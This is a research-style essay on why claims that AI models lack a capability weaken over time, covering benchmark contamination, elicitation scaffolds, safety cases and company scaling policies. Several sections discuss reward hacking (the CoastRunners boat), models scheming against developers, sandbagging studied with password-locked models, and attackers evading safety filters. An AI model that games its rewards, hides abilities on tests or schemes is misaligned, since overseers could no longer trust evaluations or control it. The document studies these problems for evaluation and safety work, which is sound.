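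*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores could differ by luck alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

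This drift can look like the decay of an inability claim. Suppose the same model, with a true score of 50, is tested against a threshold of 55. It has about a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold on a single test. Over twenty independent tests, the chance that it does so at least once is over 60 percent, and that result is the most likely to be published. Luck cannot explain a rise like the one Naptime produced, from 0.05 to 1.00. But it could easily explain a gain of three or four points after many re-tests, unless the testers repeat the winning method on new tasks.

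### Successes that were not genuine

A reported success can also be wrong because the model did something other than the task. The best-documented cause is contamination, where the model saw the test's questions or answers in training.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from public software projects, in which a model has to fix a bug or make some other change. Developers used it for well over a year as a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests checked for a setting with a particular name that the task never clearly asked for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that setting and roughly which later release had introduced it.

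OpenAI then gave GPT-5 up to 15 turns per task to draw memorised details from three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when GPT-5 gave it only a task's identification code.

These models can produce the fixes, but their successes no longer support the claim that a model can repair software it hasn't seen before. OpenAI does not estimate how many points of any score come from memory. In the same audit, it also found faults that hide capability. It examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve, and judged that 59.4 percent had tests or descriptions so flawed that even a very capable programmer might fail them. A model's true ability could therefore be above or below its published score.

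Grading errors can also inflate a model's score. In Glazunov and Brand's memory-corruption tests, some programs crashed at any unexpected character, which raised the Naptime scores. Correcting for this removed some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent gain, but most of it remained.

Sometimes the grader works as designed, but the model scores well without doing what the designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players by about 20 percent without finishing the race, so anyone who saw only the score would have wrongly concluded that it raced very well.

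METR now searches its runs for this kind of behaviour, automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs before deciding whether to change the score. Developers could also distort the result. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had few tasks in some length ranges, that many of those were security contests, and that the task descriptions are public. A company could lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on such contests. The model would be better at security contests, but its longer horizon would suggest a broader improvement.

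Undisclosed human help is the oldest reason demonstrations turn out wrong. The Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine first shown in 1770, beat many opponents because a person was hidden inside it. In AI testing, a hint in the prompt can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If Huang and Yang had not disclosed their two hints to Gemini 2.5 Pro, readers would have credited the model with solving five Olympiad problems unaided, when it had solved only three that way.

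Discovering that a success was not genuine removes the evidence for a capability, so the estimate of the model's ability goes back to where it stood before the test. It doesn't show that the capability is missing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did later solve both problems unaided.

All these faults make a test more likely to credit a model with a capability it lacks, but testers can often find them by examining what the model produced. OpenAI's evidence of contamination included the model's written reasoning, and Glazunov and Brand could inspect the crashing programs. Contamination is the hardest of these faults for outsiders to check, because the answer is correct and only the developer knows what was in the training data.

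### Able to do it, or sure to do it

People often assume that a model will do what a demonstration has shown it can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what models can do and what they actually do. Their test, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 easy questions about text and pictures, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variations.

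A family counts as reliably solved only if all 16 answers are right, four attempts at each of the four questions, as Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains. The five best of the 18 models did as follows:

| Measure | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|
| Share of single answers that were right | 96–98% |
| Families solved at least once in four tries | 100% |
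| Families solved every time | 85.8% on average (80.5–92.4%) |

The strongest models can solve every family, but they fail at least once in about one family in seven. The gap was wider for weaker models. Nearly all the models in the study could solve almost every family at least once, but the lowest score for solving families every time was 18.6 percent.

The top models are dependable on most families and erratic on a few. A model that got each answer right with a probability of 97 percent, independently of the others, would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time, but the observed rate is 85.8 percent. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, for example by miscounting objects.

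Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that a model with 96 to 98 percent accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97 percent accuracy per step, it would fail more than half of 23-step tasks. This calculation assumes independent errors, so a real model would probably do better on tasks that avoid its weak spots and worse on tasks that involve them.

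Kelly and colleagues kept an original question for the exam only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong in four tries, so the exam does not measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general. Human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8 percent of the original questions right on a single attempt, according to Faisal.

The shortfall in reliability is also a negative finding, so it can decay like any other. The models worked without web search, code or a tool for enlarging part of a picture, and they did not vote over several answers. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. More reasoning is therefore less likely to reverse the finding quickly, but a different method still could.

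The right measure depends on who is using the model. A company that lets an AI agent handle refunds needs it to be right nearly every time. For an attacker who can check each exploit, the relevant figure is one like the 100 percent in the table.

### Why protections age like inability claims

Safety evidence is often presented as a demonstrated ability to protect, such as a developer's report that a filter catches attempts to misuse its model. Such a report is a universal claim about misuse attempts, so it is less durable than a demonstration of capability, even though both are worded positively.

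Suppose a filter stops 1,000 out of 1,000 test attacks. That result will stay accurate, because an unchanged filter will stop the same attacks next year. It is much less certain that the filter will stop other attacks. By the rule of three, as many as 0.3 percent of similar attacks could still get through. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

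New attacks may also differ from those in the test, because attackers keep looking for new methods, just as researchers find better scaffolds. If a filter's errors cluster as the models' errors did in Humanity's First Exam, an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the filter can keep using that wording.

A demonstration that a model can do harm therefore usually stays true longer than a demonstration that a safeguard will prevent the harm. The developer can at least update the filter when a new attack appears, but not for a copy of the weights that somebody else holds.

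### Models that nobody can test again

A demonstration can lapse in practice when a company withdraws a model. Customers can no longer use the capability, though it remains in the weights if anyone has kept them, and researchers can no longer check old results. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. It left out others because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold or had been far behind the best models of their time. It measured a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before their developer retired them.

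When a model is no longer available, testers who saved the full record of a successful run can still check it for a faulty grader or a leaked answer, even years later, and re-score the run if they find one. A saved record of a failure shows what went wrong with the method they used, but not what the model would have done with a better one. Outsiders can therefore neither refute nor strengthen a claim that the model lacked a capability.

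Losing public access to a model is harmless if every copy of the weights has been destroyed. It matters if the developer still uses the model internally or someone has stolen it, because the last public test may be several years behind the best methods. Models with published weights, such as Qwen3-14B, avoid this problem because anyone can re-test them for as long as a copy exists, though people can also misuse them during that time.

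## What can show that a model lacks a capability?

An engineer doesn't need to test every driver, fuel and road to say that a small family car will not reach 400 km/h, because that speed takes far more power than the engine produces. Someone could fit a different engine, so the claim has to state which modifications it covers, but within those limits it is more than a guess.

Claims about AI models can rest on similar reasoning. Failed tests alone can't rule out untried methods, but testers often know something that links those methods to the ones they tried, such as a skill that all of them would require. Barnett and Thiergart allow for this when they write that a failure is not strong evidence of inability "on its own". An inability claim also doesn't have to be more certain than a demonstration.

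### When a few tests can stand for many

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a limited number of tests can establish how a fixed model performs across a whole family of tasks. In their theory, the tester can give the model inputs and see how each answer scores, but can't look inside the model.

Their positive result concerns averages. Suppose a tester wants to know a medical chatbot's average score at each of many clinics. If the clinics' questions have nothing in common, the tester has to sample each clinic separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of clinics. If the questions overlap, one shared pool can serve for all the clinics. The tester gives each question more or less weight depending on how common it is at a particular clinic. The number of tests needed is then at most proportional to

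(1 + *V*) × log(*k*/*δ*) / *ε*²

Here *k* is the number of clinics, *ε* is the margin of error and *δ* is the accepted chance of exceeding it. *V* measures how much the clinics differ from the best shared pool, and is zero if they are all alike. If each clinic draws evenly on half of an evenly weighted pool, *V* is at most 1. With *δ* at 5 percent, increasing the number of such clinics from 10 to 1,000 raises this bound by less than a factor of two. If the clinics had no overlap, the number of tests would grow about a hundredfold.

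This result requires no assumptions about how the model works. A tester could use it to show that a model with a given prompt and scaffold averages below 10 percent at every clinic. But that bounds only the score of one method, *s*(*m*), not the true capability *C*.

The negative result concerns rules without exceptions, such as a claim that a program never makes a mistake. Suppose a program takes strings of 40 binary digits, which gives it about a trillion possible inputs. One version makes no mistakes, and another fails only on a run of about 260,000 consecutive inputs at a random place. A tester who tries a million inputs has at least a 75 percent chance of missing that run, and then can't tell the two versions apart. Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help, and neither does knowing that the program is short. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks.

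The same mathematics applies when a model fails on most inputs and succeeds on a few, which is the case that matters for claims of inability. The few prompts that bring out an ability may be scattered among an enormous number that don't.

A tester who knows more about the program can avoid this problem. A parity rule looks at certain digits of the input and reports whether the number of ones among them is odd. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the tester knows that a program follows some parity rule, ten random inputs will expose a wrong one 99.9 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues don't identify any comparable structure in language models. Testers who claim that a model lacks a capability have to assume some other link between what they tried and what they didn't, and their evidence is only as good as that link.

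### Failure on much easier tasks

Failure on an easy component of a task can rule out many methods at once, since every method that needs that component will fail too. For example, a model that can't follow a ten-line program is very unlikely to find a subtle flaw in ten thousand lines.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to argue that a model is too weak to help with cyberattacks. They start with the routes to harm that take the least skill. One test is whether the model lets a technical person with no security training perform as well as an apprentice in the field. If it can't, they reason, it is unlikely to be a serious concern for harder attacks.

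Failure at one component of a task shows that a model can't do the whole task only if the component is necessary and nothing else can supply it. A model that is bad at arithmetic may look unable to keep accounts until someone gives it a calculator. The evidence is therefore stronger if no available tool can do the component for the model, and a new tool can invalidate it even if the model hasn't changed.

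A list of components can also be incomplete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case that a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 can't do serious harm by scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. According to the case, scheming on that scale would take both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what the model is and how people are using it. Showing that the agent lacks either one would therefore be enough. But the case assumes that its three-part definition of situational awareness is complete, and it lists the objection that an AI without such awareness might still cause harm.

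*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found gaps in the original argument. DeepMind had not argued that its tests covered all three parts of situational awareness. Several of the five stealth tests measured overlapping skills, so failing all five would be weaker evidence of inability than failing five separate tests. At least one of them had more to do with persuasion than stealth.

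### Distance from the threshold

How long a component argument lasts depends largely on how badly the model fails. Suppose a task has four independent steps, a model must pass all of them, and the threshold is success on half of all attempts. The model then needs to pass each step 84 percent of the time. Now compare a very weak model with one just below the threshold when someone writes a scaffold that detects a failed step and lets the model retry it once.

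| | Very weak model | Model just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each step | 5% | 82% |
| Success on the whole task | 0.0006% | 45% |
| Success on the whole task with one retry per step | 0.009% | 88% |

The scaffold multiplies the weak model's score by about 14, but the model still almost never succeeds. It would need 36 attempts at every step to reach the threshold, while a single retry is more than enough for the other model. Even the figure of 36 assumes that the weak model's rare successes are due to luck and not confined to a few easy cases.

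A low score on the whole task doesn't show that a model is far from the threshold. A model that passes each of ten steps 70 percent of the time completes the task on only 3 percent of attempts, but one retry per step would raise that to 39 percent. GPT-4 Turbo's score was similarly low, at 0.05, before it rose to 1.00 with Naptime. Testers therefore need to measure the steps separately, with more than one method, before they conclude from a low score that a model is far below the threshold.

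Barnett and Thiergart raise the possibility that a model learns a missing skill from its prompt. This also matters most for near misses, because it is much more plausible for a model at 82 percent than for one at 5 percent. An inability claim about the very weak model could reasonably last for as long as people use the model, provided that no tool takes over the hard steps. The next decent scaffold could overturn the claim about the model just below the threshold.

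### Failure after training on the task

A model that fails with every prompt may still succeed after further training, so failure after training is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability. OpenAI ran one of the most thorough tests of this kind before it published the weights of its model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, mainly using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

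For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a command line and a web browser. They tested it on professional-level challenges and on five simulated networks. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. On the networks, it and every other model they tried scored zero unless given hints. Because the model had trained on a related task and not on the networks, its zero is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability than a failure after training on the networks themselves would be.

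The training improved biology scores much more. Some of that gain came from the model no longer refusing requests, and some from greater skill. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data specifically for that task.

This kind of evidence assumes that the training would have worked if the model had been able to learn the task. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) show in *RL Grokking Recipe* how that assumption can fail. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles in an invented programming language that no model could have seen. In one family of puzzles, it solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement, because no attempt earned a reward. Rewarding partly correct programs helped at first, but progress stalled after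 about 100 training steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct.

They then combined the two methods, starting with partial credit and switching to a reward for complete solutions only. The model solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles for about another 450 steps, then its success rate jumped to nearly 100 percent. A tester who had tried only one kind of reward would have seen the model fail even after training on exactly the right task, and would have underestimated what training could achieve.

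Sun and colleagues believe the model learned a new strategy, so their result doesn't show that a user with prompts alone could have solved the puzzles. The result does matter when the budget includes training. Partial credit could help only because some failed programs were better than others, which was a sign that the model was closer to success than its score of zero implied. Testers can check for similar differences among failed programs.

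Training is also less reliable when nobody can provide correct examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods meant for tasks beyond human ability. These methods train a model on easier tasks or without any answers. The researchers built data sets with three difficulties common in real data, such as questions that have no definite answer, and no method reliably handled any of the three.

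A model's failure at a task after being trained on it is most convincing as evidence of a missing capability when the training used good examples and brought out similar abilities in other models. This evidence should hold up against small changes in prompting, but it weakens when someone finds a better training method or better data.

### A plateau under several methods

Testers can also argue that they tried several different methods and none helped much. After their main training run on cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues tried training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful attempts, having it choose the best of several possible next actions, and taking the best of several complete attempts. None added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common of many answers didn't help.

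Failure by several methods is better evidence than the plateau AISI often looks for, where success stops rising as the model uses more tokens, because a single method can level off for reasons of its own. But this holds only if the methods would fail for different reasons. In this case they shared an important limitation, a simple scaffold with basic tools. Wallace and colleagues point out that other researchers have done better with scaffolds that track progress and delegate parts of a task to helpers.

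They also report that most of gpt-oss's failures weren't specific to cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. A better scaffold might reduce these problems, so a gain of only a few points from other methods is weak evidence that the model was at its limit.

Plateaus during training can mislead for a different reason. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of long flat stretches like the one Sun and colleagues saw. Before a model can solve long problems properly, it gets most of its rewards from lucky guesses and learns almost nothing from them. Its score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly to near-perfect.

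A plateau is probably the shortest-lived of these kinds of evidence, because one method of a new type can end it. It lasts longer if the methods already tried differ, for example if one changes the tools, another changes the weights, and a third changes how the model divides up the task.

### Scores in line with related models

Developers often train families of models that differ mainly in size. If a model's score falls between those of the smaller and larger models in its family, the testers are less likely to have mishandled that particular model. A larger model's failure after a thorough search for the capability is even better evidence that the smaller model lacks it, since a larger model can usually do whatever a smaller one can.

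This assumes that scores on the task rise predictably with size, which they often don't. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as models improved overall, fluctuated, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the test's setup. Scores on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that set the test up differently.

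A year later, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concluded that better scoring removes some, but not all, of the irregularity. Predictions are more reliable when they are based on how well a model predicts text, provided all the models were trained on the same data. The argument from related models is therefore strongest when the models belong to one family and the developer has already seen a smooth trend on the task.

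Even a perfect trend can't reveal a mistake that affects every model. GPT-4 Turbo's original score on CyberSecEval 2 didn't look odd beside the others, because the same prompt was lowering several models' scores. A new method can undermine claims of inability about a whole family of models at once.

Wallace and colleagues relied on a comparison of this kind. Their specially trained version of gpt-oss scored below o3, another OpenAI model, on almost every test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. The comparison is useful, but it makes the claim that gpt-oss lacks a capability depend on the same claim about o3. If someone later got o3 over the threshold, the argument for gpt-oss would be much weaker, even with no new evidence about gpt-oss.

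### A search stronger than the attacker's

When the risk is misuse, testers only have to outdo the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either.

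The same red team could not outdo everyone who works with AI in public. But the lone terrorists mostly depend on what those people publish, which the red team can also read. Redwood Research therefore recommends repeating the search from time to time with the latest methods. Each result would then need to hold only until the next search, provided that the developer still controls the weights.

Goemans and colleagues similarly match the testing effort to the attacker. A fairly limited search may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For the most capable attackers, testers should use the best known tools, scaffolds and training, and keep revising them until further work brings little improvement. Ideally, they would stop only when they knew of no method likely to produce a large gain. Even then, a state might have resources the testers lack, such as a private collection of software flaws to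 train on. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that a somewhat better search by an attacker would not make the model dangerous.

Testers can change a model's weights or internal signals, which most attackers can't do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some of these methods correlates with how well new prompt-based attacks work.

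Publishing the weights removes most of this advantage. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer then has to consider every version of the model that others might create, and should treat hostile fine-tuning as a necessary part of testing. Unlike most testers, Wallace and colleagues described the attacker they had in mind. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but has technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, a combination few criminals would have.

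By retrying alone, gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. That might be practical for someone looking for flaws in public code on their own computer, but it would deter an attacker who has to avoid notice on a live system. A claim that a model lacks a capability can therefore hold for one attacker but not for another with the same model and budget.

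OpenAI could compare its search with what attackers could do in August 2025, but that comparison becomes outdated as public methods improve, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

### Measuring the miss rate with planted abilities

All these arguments are stronger if testers know how often they miss an ability that a model has. They can estimate this miss rate by planting abilities. One group prepares models that can do certain tasks better than they normally do, and records how much better. Another group then tries to bring out the full performance without being told how. The estimated miss rate is the share of planted abilities that the second group fails to recover.

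Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested capability elicitation on tasks that included coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest in which testers had limited time to examine five models, two of which had planted abilities.

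| What the testers tried | What they recovered | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Unreliable, and some ordinary models gained more than one that had a planted ability | Taylor and colleagues |
| Training on one correct example of the task | Full performance in both models | Taylor and colleagues |
| Training on one correct example with a long answer | Often most of the ability | Greenblatt and colleagues |
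| Training on a few hundred multiple-choice answers | Most of the ability | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Training on a weaker model's answers | Often far less than the full ability, however many answers they used | Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Most of the ability in coding, less in mathematics, where the model's first attempts were very poor | Greenblatt and colleagues |
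| Training on other tasks | The ability in one model, but not reliably in the other | Taylor and colleagues |

Training on good examples of the right task works best. But the second row describes what the method can do, which is more than the testers achieved in the contest. They had 80 hours for the stage that allowed training, and ran out of time before they could apply the method to tests that involve tools. One of the two models had its planted ability on such a test, so they missed it. Taylor and colleagues later recovered it with the same method. A safety argument depends on how often the testers miss an ability, and they missed one of two, even though the method can find both.

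A higher score after training does not always mean that the training recovered an existing ability, because it sometimes taught the models something new. The model that had been missed gained about 35 points, although only 13 points of ability had been planted, and one ordinary model gained 10 points on a science test.

Two planted abilities are also far too few to establish a miss rate. If testers recover both of two independently planted abilities, the calculation behind the rule of three lets them say with 95 percent confidence only that their miss rate is below 78 percent. In the earlier example, a failed search with a miss rate that high would lower the probability that a model has a capability only from 30 to 25 percent. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 10 percent, the testers would have to recover all of 29 planted abilities. Taylor and colleagues say that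 their ten models, counting those in a practice round, can't support statistical guarantees.

A measured rate is useful only if real undiscovered abilities resemble the planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real ones may be harder to reach, because their models had been trained in the skills the testers were looking for. In one small experiment, more deeply hidden abilities took two to four times as many examples to recover. The method also tests only for abilities that some prompt could bring out, so even a perfect record would not show that testers can find abilities that a new scaffold or a long training run would add.

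### Models that act on their own

Barnett and Thiergart would accept some of this when the danger is people misusing the model. They think testers could probably outdo amateurs, at least if the weights are secure and the testers have tools that attackers lack. They doubt that testers could match a state. They note that much of what states can do is secret, so outsiders can't tell how good a search would have to be. A state may also have little reason to work hard on a model that is weaker than its own experts, unless the model would make attacks far cheaper or allow many more of them.

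It is harder to set an upper limit on what a model can do when it acts on its own, because testers have no outside attacker's search to compare with their own. Training the model on examples won't show whether it has an ability that people lack. For instance, nobody could write the examples needed to test whether a model can discover a new type of software flaw. A model might also underperform on tests on purpose.

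These objections most weaken arguments from a strong search. They weaken the argument from missing components less, since a model that can't do a necessary step will fail at the task whether or not a person directs it. That argument may be enough to show that a very weak model lacks a capability. The safety case for the Gemini 2.5 agent used this kind of argument about a model acting on its own, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* predicts that any future version of the safety case will drop the claim of inability.

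## How do safety cases and company policies treat old negative results?

A developer that judges a model too weak to be dangerous may rely on that finding for months or years, while other people keep finding better ways to use the model. Published safety cases and company policies mostly deal with this by planning tests of newer models. Their provisions for reassessing models already in use are much more limited.

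### From "did not" to "cannot"

Goemans and colleagues wrote their cyber safety case in November 2024 as a template for developers to fill in. Its argument starts with a test result, for example that the model "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline" on tasks about finding software flaws, and ends with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That final claim covers whatever people do with the model after its release, so the steps in between have to account for methods that did not exist when the model was tested.

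Most of the evidence that Goemans and colleagues accept for adequate elicitation is about how the testers worked. The testers should keep refining their methods until they see no more spurious failures, meaning failures unrelated to the capability. They should write up the process and give the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent reviewers. The developer can add evidence that it followed outside guidelines, such as METR's, or that it passed an audit of its quality management.

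The transcripts are probably more useful than the audit. A reviewer who read the CyberSecEval 2 transcripts could have noticed that the prompt left the model no room to reason, which an audit of company procedures would probably have missed. Neither the transcripts nor an audit could reveal a technique that nobody had invented yet.

Goemans and colleagues suggest two protections against techniques developed later. The first is the low threshold they also recommend against well-resourced attackers. The second is to monitor code repositories, research papers and public leaderboards for AI agents to see how people are improving similar models, though they acknowledge that some people have reasons to hide their improvements. They don't specify how low the threshold should be, or how large a gain on a leaderboard should prompt a new test. A threshold that allowed for a jump as large as Naptime's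 would have to be close to zero, and few useful models would stay below it.

The template also depends on an assumption, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, that underelicitation (failing to bring out a model's full ability) has only two key sources. One is "prosaic" underelicitation, in which testers put in too little effort to match the kind of attacker they have in mind. The other is sandbagging. But the low first scores on the 2025 Olympiad don't fit either description well. Testers can apply the best methods of the day to a cooperative model and still miss abilities that the next method will bring out.

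Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which developers can list and test for, and novel ones, which they may not foresee. For novel attacks, the developer plans for surprises after release by monitoring how people use the model, promising to revise the safety case if new risks appear, and keeping an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. A new scaffold that makes a model better at conventional attacks falls under the other part of the argument, which relies on tests already done.

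A developer could easily extend the promise to revise so that it covers new scaffolds. The emergency procedure is harder to rely on because a developer can't recall a model whose weights are public. Goemans and colleagues also point out that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues list as an area for further work. If a developer treats an inability claim as simply true, the claim can't gradually lose support as better scaffolds come out, so it stands until somebody refutes it or the developer gives it up.

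### How long was DeepMind's case good for?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth or the situational awareness for harmful scheming. DeepMind's researchers expected the case to hold into the near future, including for "immediate successors" within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* criticises that limit as informal and not tied to measurable criteria.

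The reviewers want developers to state how long a safety case is valid, justify that period, and explain "what observed behavior would result in it becoming invalid". A date alone would not satisfy them, because the developer's own work may undermine the case before the date arrives. Until the next assessment, the company will be trying to build the abilities whose absence is supposed to make its model safe. An agent with more situational awareness can do more useful work by itself. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception requires a sense of what other people know and believe, which also helps in ordinary conversation.

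That worry is mostly about newer models. For a fixed model, a more important gap is that the reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the weights, the agent with its scaffold, or the whole system in which people use it. DeepMind did not explain what it assumed about later changes to the scaffold, so a better scaffold might refute the case or fall outside it. Either way, someone at the company would have to notice, and the published case doesn't assign that responsibility to anyone.

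In aviation, rail and nuclear energy, companies maintain a safety case for as long as the system is in use. The reviewers say an AI safety case should list conditions that force a reassessment, such as a model update, a wider deployment or a jump in capability. They also say the developer should collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses and use them to update its estimate of the remaining risk. The case should state the model version, the setting and the capability thresholds beyond which it no longer holds. Without such maintenance, the reviewers write, even a well-constructed case "degrades silently as the system and its environment evolve".

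DeepMind's safety case depends on the model failing certain tests, so the company could set a simple condition that voids the case if anyone, using any scaffold, gets the model to pass more than a stated number of those tests. The company would then at least have to check new scaffolds, which it might otherwise overlook.

When the reviewers graded the test results, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They gave the same two grades for situational awareness. The claims about real use, which are the ones that matter, therefore had weak support even on the day of publication, and a well-justified expiry date would not have changed that.

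The review has limits too. Its six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind, which may hold unpublished documents. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, but couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. A three-month review also takes up most of a four-month period of validity, and this one came out in April 2026, when the case was nearly a year old.

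### A result that covers models not yet built

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* discusses duration partly because of a rule in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document in which Google summarises the model and its tests. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which it considers the risk of severe harm to be heightened, and alert thresholds, which serve as an early warning. According to the paper, if a model does not reach the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google tested in early 2025 did not reach an alert threshold, so the rule applied.

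The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to cover gains from new scaffolds as well as from training. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that the critical level is 80, the alert threshold is 60, and the tested model scores 50. If the next model is 20 points better, it will score 70 by the same method, and the assumption holds. If instead a new scaffold adds 15 points to the old model, that model will reach 65, which is also below the critical level. But if the new model also gains 15 points from the scaffold, it will reach 85, so a company that allowed only for progress in training would make the gap too small.

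In this example, the tested model is less likely to cross the threshold than its successor, since only better elicitation can raise its score. But the rule, as the reviewers describe it, sets no date for retesting it. Once the company has a newer model to test, its finding about the old one could stand indefinitely.

### Anthropic's change from re-testing to reporting

Anthropic's policy has a longer public history than DeepMind's safety case, and the company has published reasons for many of its revisions. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks and has gone through nine versions since September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Keeping that commitment depends on regular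 testing, because the company has to know how close its models are to that level.

Anthropic (2026) says it extended the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The latest round had finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation. The change is reasonable. Repeating tests that share a blind spot adds little evidence, so two careful rounds a year may well reveal more than four hurried ones. However, the company has to rely on each result for twice as long.

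In the same entry, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought this was unlikely to have hidden much capability, although Davidson and colleagues had reported large gains from step-by-step prompting a year earlier. Anthropic said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

Anthropic's early policy also included a "6x scaling buffer" as a margin for progress. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish this margin and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It explained that its techniques could not predict a margin with confidence. By May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model with its existing protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That rule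 gives no number, so an outsider can't check whether a particular margin was large enough.

Claims that a model lacks a capability then became harder to make. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Ruling it out took more subjective judgement than the company liked. To avoid resting its safety argument on that judgement alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

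Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. The main reason it gave, which had little to do with elicitation, was that if one company stops to add protections while its competitors carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The new version therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and the protections against them.

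Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover "all publicly deployed models", as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. This helps with old findings because the reports must still cover a released model after a newer one appears.

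The rules for Risk Reports require Anthropic to give evaluation results and other evidence for each model, but the evaluations don't have to be new, so the company could meet the rules for an older model by repeating last year's results. It can also analyse similar models together. The rules don't mention elicitation, so the people who write each report decide how much to allow for elicitation methods that may appear later.

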